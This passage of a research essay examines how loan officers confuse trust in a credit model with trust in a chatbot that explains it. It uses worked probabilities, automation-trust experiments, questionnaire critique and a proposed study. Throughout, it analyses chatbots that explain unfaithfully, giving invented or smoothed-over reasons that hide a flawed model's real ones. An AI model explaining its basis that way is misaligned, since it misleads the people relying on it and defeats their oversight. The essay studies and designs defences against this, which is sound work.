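For any one application, the model may be sound or flawed, and the chatbot may explain the model faithfully or unfaithfully. Each combination can lead the expert to a different mistake.

| | Faithful chatbot | Unfaithful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | Rejecting good advice because the true reasons sound odd | Blaming the model for the chatbot's error |
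| Flawed model | Blaming the chatbot for a flaw it reported correctly | Following bad advice because the reasons sound sensible |

Even when both systems work, the officer can make a mistake, because a good model may use patterns that lenders don't know about. Perhaps very small loans defaulted more often in the bank's records, so the model gives them lower scores. The chatbot reports this correctly, but the officer dismisses the explanation as nonsense.

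If the model is sound but the chatbot gets the sign of a factor's effect wrong, a loan officer may reject a good recommendation. After a few such errors, she may stop using a model that is usually right. An unfaithful explanation can also mislead her without looking wrong. If the chatbot gives reasons that sound better than the model's real ones, she may make the right decision on a loan but come away with a false idea of how the model works.

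Now suppose that the model really does give applicants better scores for missed payments, and the chatbot reports this. An officer who has often seen chatbots make things up may assume that this one has garbled the explanation. She would then mistake a flaw in the model for an error by the chatbot, and follow the score anyway.

The most dangerous combination is a flawed model and a chatbot that makes it sound sensible, because nothing on the screen gives the user a reason to check. ECHO made a model sound sensible in this way when it gave a heart patient ordinary medical advice that had little to do with the model's prediction.

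### How much one error should count

Some invented numbers show how suspicious the officer ought to be. Suppose the model goes wrong on 10% of applications and the chatbot on 10%, independently of each other, and either fault puts an obvious error in the text. Out of 1,000 applications, the average counts would be:

| | Faithful chatbot | Chatbot misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 810 | 90 |
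| Flawed model | 90 | 10 |

The officer sees an error in 190 applications, and the model is at fault in 100 of them:

$$P(\text{model fault} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.10}{1 - 0.90 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.10}{0.19} \approx 0.53$$

Seeing the error raises the probability of a model fault from 10% to about 53%, and the probability of a chatbot fault by the same amount. The two probabilities add up to more than 100% because both systems are at fault in ten cases. At this point the officer is right to suspect the model.

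She then looks up the SHAP value for missed payments and finds that it is negative, so the chatbot misreported it. The chatbot misreports in 100 of the 1,000 applications, and the model is at fault in ten of those. The probability of a model fault is therefore back to 10%, where it was before she saw the error. Statisticians call this "explaining away" because the chatbot's fault is enough to account for the error, which is then no longer evidence against the model. If the SHAP value had been positive, as the chatbot wrote, the model would have been at fault.

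An officer who can't see the SHAP values might reject the recommendation whenever she notices an error. She would then reject 90 sound recommendations along with the 100 flawed ones.

The probability returns to exactly 10% only if the two faults are independent. They may not be, since an unusual application could cause errors in both systems. Suppose the chatbot still misreports 10% of the time overall, but 30% of the time when the model is flawed. If the chatbot is then shown to have made an error, there is a 30% chance that the model was at fault too. Some loss of trust in the model can therefore be reasonable, especially if the same careless supplier built both.

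So far, every fault has been visible, so an explanation with no visible errors has meant that the model was sound. Suppose instead that the chatbot hides 80% of the model's flaws by replacing absurd reasons with sensible ones, and that it makes a visible error of its own in 10% of the cases where the model is sound. The explanation then has no visible errors in 80 of the 100 flawed cases and 810 of the 900 sound ones.

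$$P(\text{model fault} \mid \text{clean text}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.08}{0.89} \approx 0.09$$

A faultless explanation lowers the probability of a model fault only from 10% to 9%, but it would probably reassure most officers much more than that. Visible errors have also become weaker evidence of a model fault, because only 20 of the 110 errors she sees (18%) come from the model. If the chatbot smoothed over 90% of the model's flaws, a clean explanation would not change the probability of a model fault, and if it smoothed over more than that, a clean explanation would slightly raise that probability.

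The SHAP values could expose the 80 hidden flaws, because they would still include the positive value for missed payments. But many wrong predictions rest on sensible reasons. If a borrower with a clean record loses her job a month later, the officer could not have foreseen it from either the text or the SHAP values.

### One unreliable aid among several

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two ways of trusting a system with several parts. Someone with component-specific trust judges each part on its own record. With system-wide trust, a failure in one part also changes how much the person trusts the others.

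In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants performed a tracking task that simulated a drone mission and watched two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises the version that Keller and Rice published in 2010, in which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one.

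With only two aids, one bad aid makes up half the system, so later experiments added more. In 2010, Rice and Geels used four gauges, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one, and dropped the tracking task so that participants could concentrate. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid) reports that the system-wide effect persisted even when participants received accurate, detailed information about each aid. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes another experiment with four gauges and aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved participants' performance, but how often they agreed with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

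Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Its errors still made participants less willing to depend on the perfect aids, and false alarms reduced that willingness more than missed faults did. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported the same pattern in a journal article that year.

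Rice and colleagues' summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Someone who averaged would treat two aids that were 100% and 75% reliable as if both were 87.5% reliable. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, the average is about 96%, so averaging would lower trust in the good aids only slightly. A large drop with eight aids would therefore mean that people gave the bad aid much more than an equal weight, while a small drop might come from averaging alone.

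Surveys give some idea of how much one device's failure lowers trust in others, though only for imagined failures. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a flight and rate their trust in five of the plane's automated devices. In one version of the flight, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. People who read that version gave lower ratings overall (p = 0.003). In most cases, trust in the autopilot and the other unrelated devices was lower by nearly as much as trust in the masks.

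Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans and asked another 120 about a rental car with a faulty fuel light. Trust fell overall in both surveys, but it fell much more for some devices than for others, a difference that was not clear in the European survey. The researchers conclude that distrust spread to the working devices, but they report no separate test for those devices, so the failed device may account for much of the overall fall.

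The passengers may also not have been mistaken, since a plane with faulty oxygen masks may be badly maintained. The gauge experiments are better evidence of misplaced distrust, because participants watched the perfect aids keep giving right answers.

People can learn to judge the components of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes two experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, but participants' trust in the other two could stay the same. Those experiments ran over several sessions, while most experiments that found people trusting or distrusting a system as a whole gave participants little practice. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light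 on the dynamics* also reports that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. A loan officer who has worked with a model for a year may therefore be better at separating trust in the model from trust in the chatbot than a volunteer who uses it for an hour.

### Four rooms and one voice

In the gauge experiments, each aid had its own gauge. A chatbot that speaks for a model is more like a voice assistant that controls several devices, an arrangement Lopez and colleagues tested. They asked 82 students to adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the rest had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

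The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. In the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time, and the assistant reported each failure. After each stage, students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
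| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

Trust in the living room fell in both groups. Trust in the other rooms did not change significantly with four voices, but it rose a lot with one voice.

Lopez and colleagues interpret the result as showing that students trusted the system as a whole when it had one voice and trusted each component separately when it had four. They also suggest that students who heard one voice may have been learning how reliable the other rooms were. Those rooms never failed, so a rating of 65 was closer to the truth than one of 42. The students may also have reasoned that an assistant that reported its failures in the living room could be believed when it reported success elsewhere. If so, reporting one component's failures increased trust in the others, which would be useful to know when designing a chatbot that reports on a model.

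The number of voices made no significant difference to how often students used the automation (p = 0.295), though the averages suggest a possible effect. With a single voice, students' use of automation in the three reliable rooms rose from about 35% of the time to about 51%, while with four voices it stayed at about 35%.

Separate voices may have worked because students saw them as separate agents. In an earlier experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, participants treated four drones as a group even though the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Showing the chatbot and the model's score in different colours may not be enough to make users see them as separate.

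### From gauges and lights to a chatbot

We might expect more confusion with a chatbot. In the gauge experiments, participants could compare each aid with its own gauge. The officer may learn about the model's reasons only through the chatbot's text, so she might be unable to judge the model and the chatbot separately even if she tried. She also gets little feedback. The students learned within seconds whether the lights had changed, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower will repay.

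On the other hand, the gauge aids all did the same job, so it was natural to treat them as a group. A credit model and a chatbot do different jobs, and many people already know that chatbots make things up. They may find it easy to think "the score is probably fine, but I wouldn't rely on the description".

The gauge experiments also tested only whether an unreliable aid affects trust in reliable ones. The persuasive explanations in the loan and skin experiments raise the opposite concern, that a fluent chatbot will increase trust in a flawed model. Trust did rise in the smart-home experiment, but only for rooms where it was warranted. I can only guess from these results how a chatbot would affect trust in a model, and an experiment with a real model and chatbot would be far more informative than further argument from the gauge experiments.

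### What trust questionnaires ask about

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire for trust in automation. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) lists its 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. They include "The system is deceptive", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". All 12 refer to "the system" without mentioning any part of it.

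Asking people to rate statements about "the system" works well enough when there is only one system. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used the same 12 statements with people who planned trips, answered quiz questions and summarised articles with a language model. At the bank, the loan officer would have to decide what "the system" meant. She might think of the chatbot when she rated "deceptive", because it is the part that talks, and of the credit model when she rated "dependable". Her total score would then mix her opinions of the chatbot and the credit model in unknown proportions.

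Other questionnaires have the same problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated whether "the AI system" was competent at checking facts and whether it was honest. If one system checked the facts and another explained the result, the two statements would seem to be about different systems.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, reports that in 2025 McGrath and colleagues validated the 12-statement scale for current AI and produced a three-statement version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made the system more or less trustworthy. Such a scale can show that trust has been damaged, but not which part of the system people blame.

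Some chatbot experiments asked about trust in only one part of the system. Slack and colleagues had health workers rate their trust in the interface, while Truss and colleagues had readers rate their trust in the model's prediction. A study could ask about both. Lopez and colleagues asked about each room separately but did not ask about the voice.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), which reports an experiment on an AI that corrects a human adviser, shows how to word such questions. Students rated how competent, honest and fair "your advisor" had been in planning their courses, which directed them to rate the adviser and not the AI. At the bank, the questions could name "the credit model" and "the chatbot", and because the scale has only three statements, it would be practical to ask everything twice. Researchers would also need to check that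 people knew which system had calculated the score, because someone who thinks the chatbot calculated it will rate the same thing twice.

### When ratings and behaviour part ways

Better questions would still measure only attitudes, and as Raees and Papangelis note, people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a gap between trust and use in interviews with students, who described AI as bad at mathematics but used it heavily because it was available at two in the morning. They trusted human experts more but were less inclined to turn to them, partly for social reasons. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found a similar gap among aviators. Their questionnaire answers alone were not enough to predict their use of automation, which depended more on the task and workload. In the loan experiment, the GPT-4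 group followed wrong advice most often but did not report the most trust.

The gap may be narrower for some kinds of trust than others. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants approved or rejected an expert's recommendation before and after talking to a chatbot. Versions of the chatbot differed in warmth and in how far they tailored replies to the situation. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance (p = 0.040). It is therefore probably more useful for the bank to ask whether the chatbot seems competent than whether it seems friendly or well-meaning.

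### An experiment that could tell the two apart

To separate the two kinds of trust, an experiment has to independently vary the model's accuracy and how faithfully the chatbot explains the model. For example, loan officers could review old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. Each officer would decide alone, then decide again after seeing the model's score and the chatbot's explanation.

The chatbot needs two ways of being unfaithful, because an odd error and a smooth one should have different effects. An odd text might claim that missed payments raised the score when they lowered it. A smooth text would replace the model's real reasons with others that sound sensible. With 48 applications, the cases might divide like this:

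| | Faithful text | Odd false text | Smooth false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Model wrong | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The model is right 75% of the time in every column, so a false text from the chatbot gives officers no reason to doubt the model's recommendation. The researchers should tell officers that the model and the chatbot fail independently. Otherwise, an officer might reasonably treat a chatbot error as a reason to trust the model less.

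A few unusually believable model errors could account for the result, as they may have done in the loan experiment. To avoid this, researchers could train two credit models and choose applications on which they disagree. Because one of the two must be right, the same application could come with good advice for some officers and bad advice for others, with genuine SHAP values in both cases. Researchers should also vary the kind of text that different officers see with each application. Many of the cases where the model is wrong should have SHAP values that a loan officer would question, because smooth text can only hide a problem if the SHAP values reveal one.

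Half of the officers would see the SHAP values next to the text, and the other half would see only the text. After each case, every officer would rate from 0 to 100 how likely the recommendation was to be right and, separately, how likely the text was to describe the model's reasons accurately.

The main measure would be how far a chatbot error spills over onto the model:

$$\text{spillover} = \frac{\text{fall in confidence in the model}}{\text{fall in confidence in the chatbot}}$$

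Both falls are differences in confidence between faithful texts and odd false ones, at the same level of model accuracy. Suppose that among officers who can see the SHAP values, odd errors reduce confidence in the chatbot from 80 to 40 and confidence in the model from 75 to 60. The spillover is the fall for the model divided by the fall for the chatbot, which is 15/40, or about 0.38. A value of 0 would mean complete separation, and a value of 1 would mean that confidence in the model fell as much as confidence in the chatbot. If confidence in the chatbot hardly changes, officers have not noticed the errors and the ratio is meaningless.

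Other results would be informative too:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| RAIR is lower with odd false texts, even with SHAP values visible | Officers reject good advice because of the chatbot's errors |
| Confidence in the chatbot falls when it faithfully reports a flaw in the model | Officers blame the chatbot for the model's flaw |
| RSR is lower with smooth false texts than with faithful ones | The chatbot persuades officers to follow bad advice |
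| The two ratings separate but decisions do not | Officers know which system failed but still act as if both had |

Loan officers who see only the text cannot directly tell a fluent but false text from a faithful one. If their confidence in the chatbot differs between the two, they are probably judging plausibility. It would help to have other loan officers rate the plausibility of every text beforehand.

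The experiment would need many officers, because only a few of each officer's decisions count towards RSR. With 200 officers, half of them seeing SHAP values, and 60% of initial decisions correct, each half would supply about 180 of these decisions with smooth false texts (100 × 3 × 0.6). That would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points between the halves. If each officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, the difference would have to be slightly larger. The 48 cases would also need at least two sessions, but the practice may make officers better at separating the two systems.

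Fixed texts let researchers control what officers read but leave out the conversation. A later version of the study could let officers choose among prepared questions, each with a faithful and an unfaithful answer. If officers typed whatever they liked to a live chatbot, researchers would have to check every reply afterwards and could not decide in advance which officers received unfaithful ones.

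### Showing the model's own output

The bank could show the score, the main SHAP values and the applicant's details in a panel beside the chat. An ordinary program would fill the panel, so the chatbot could not alter the figures. In the worked example, the panel let the officer return from 53% to 10% when the chatbot was at fault, and find flaws that the chatbot had obscured.

But she has to look at the panel and understand it, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a link to a source. Raw output can also be persuasive, as the dashboard was in the loan experiment.

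A program could also mark any sentence that contradicts the SHAP values. This check would miss invented causes, so the panel should show which claims the program has checked. Otherwise, an officer might assume that an unmarked sentence has been verified.

The error could also come from SHAP, which only approximates the model and could show a positive value for missed payments even if the model doesn't reward them. The officer could check this by removing the missed payments from the applicant's record and running the model again. If the score goes down, the model does count them in this applicant's favour.
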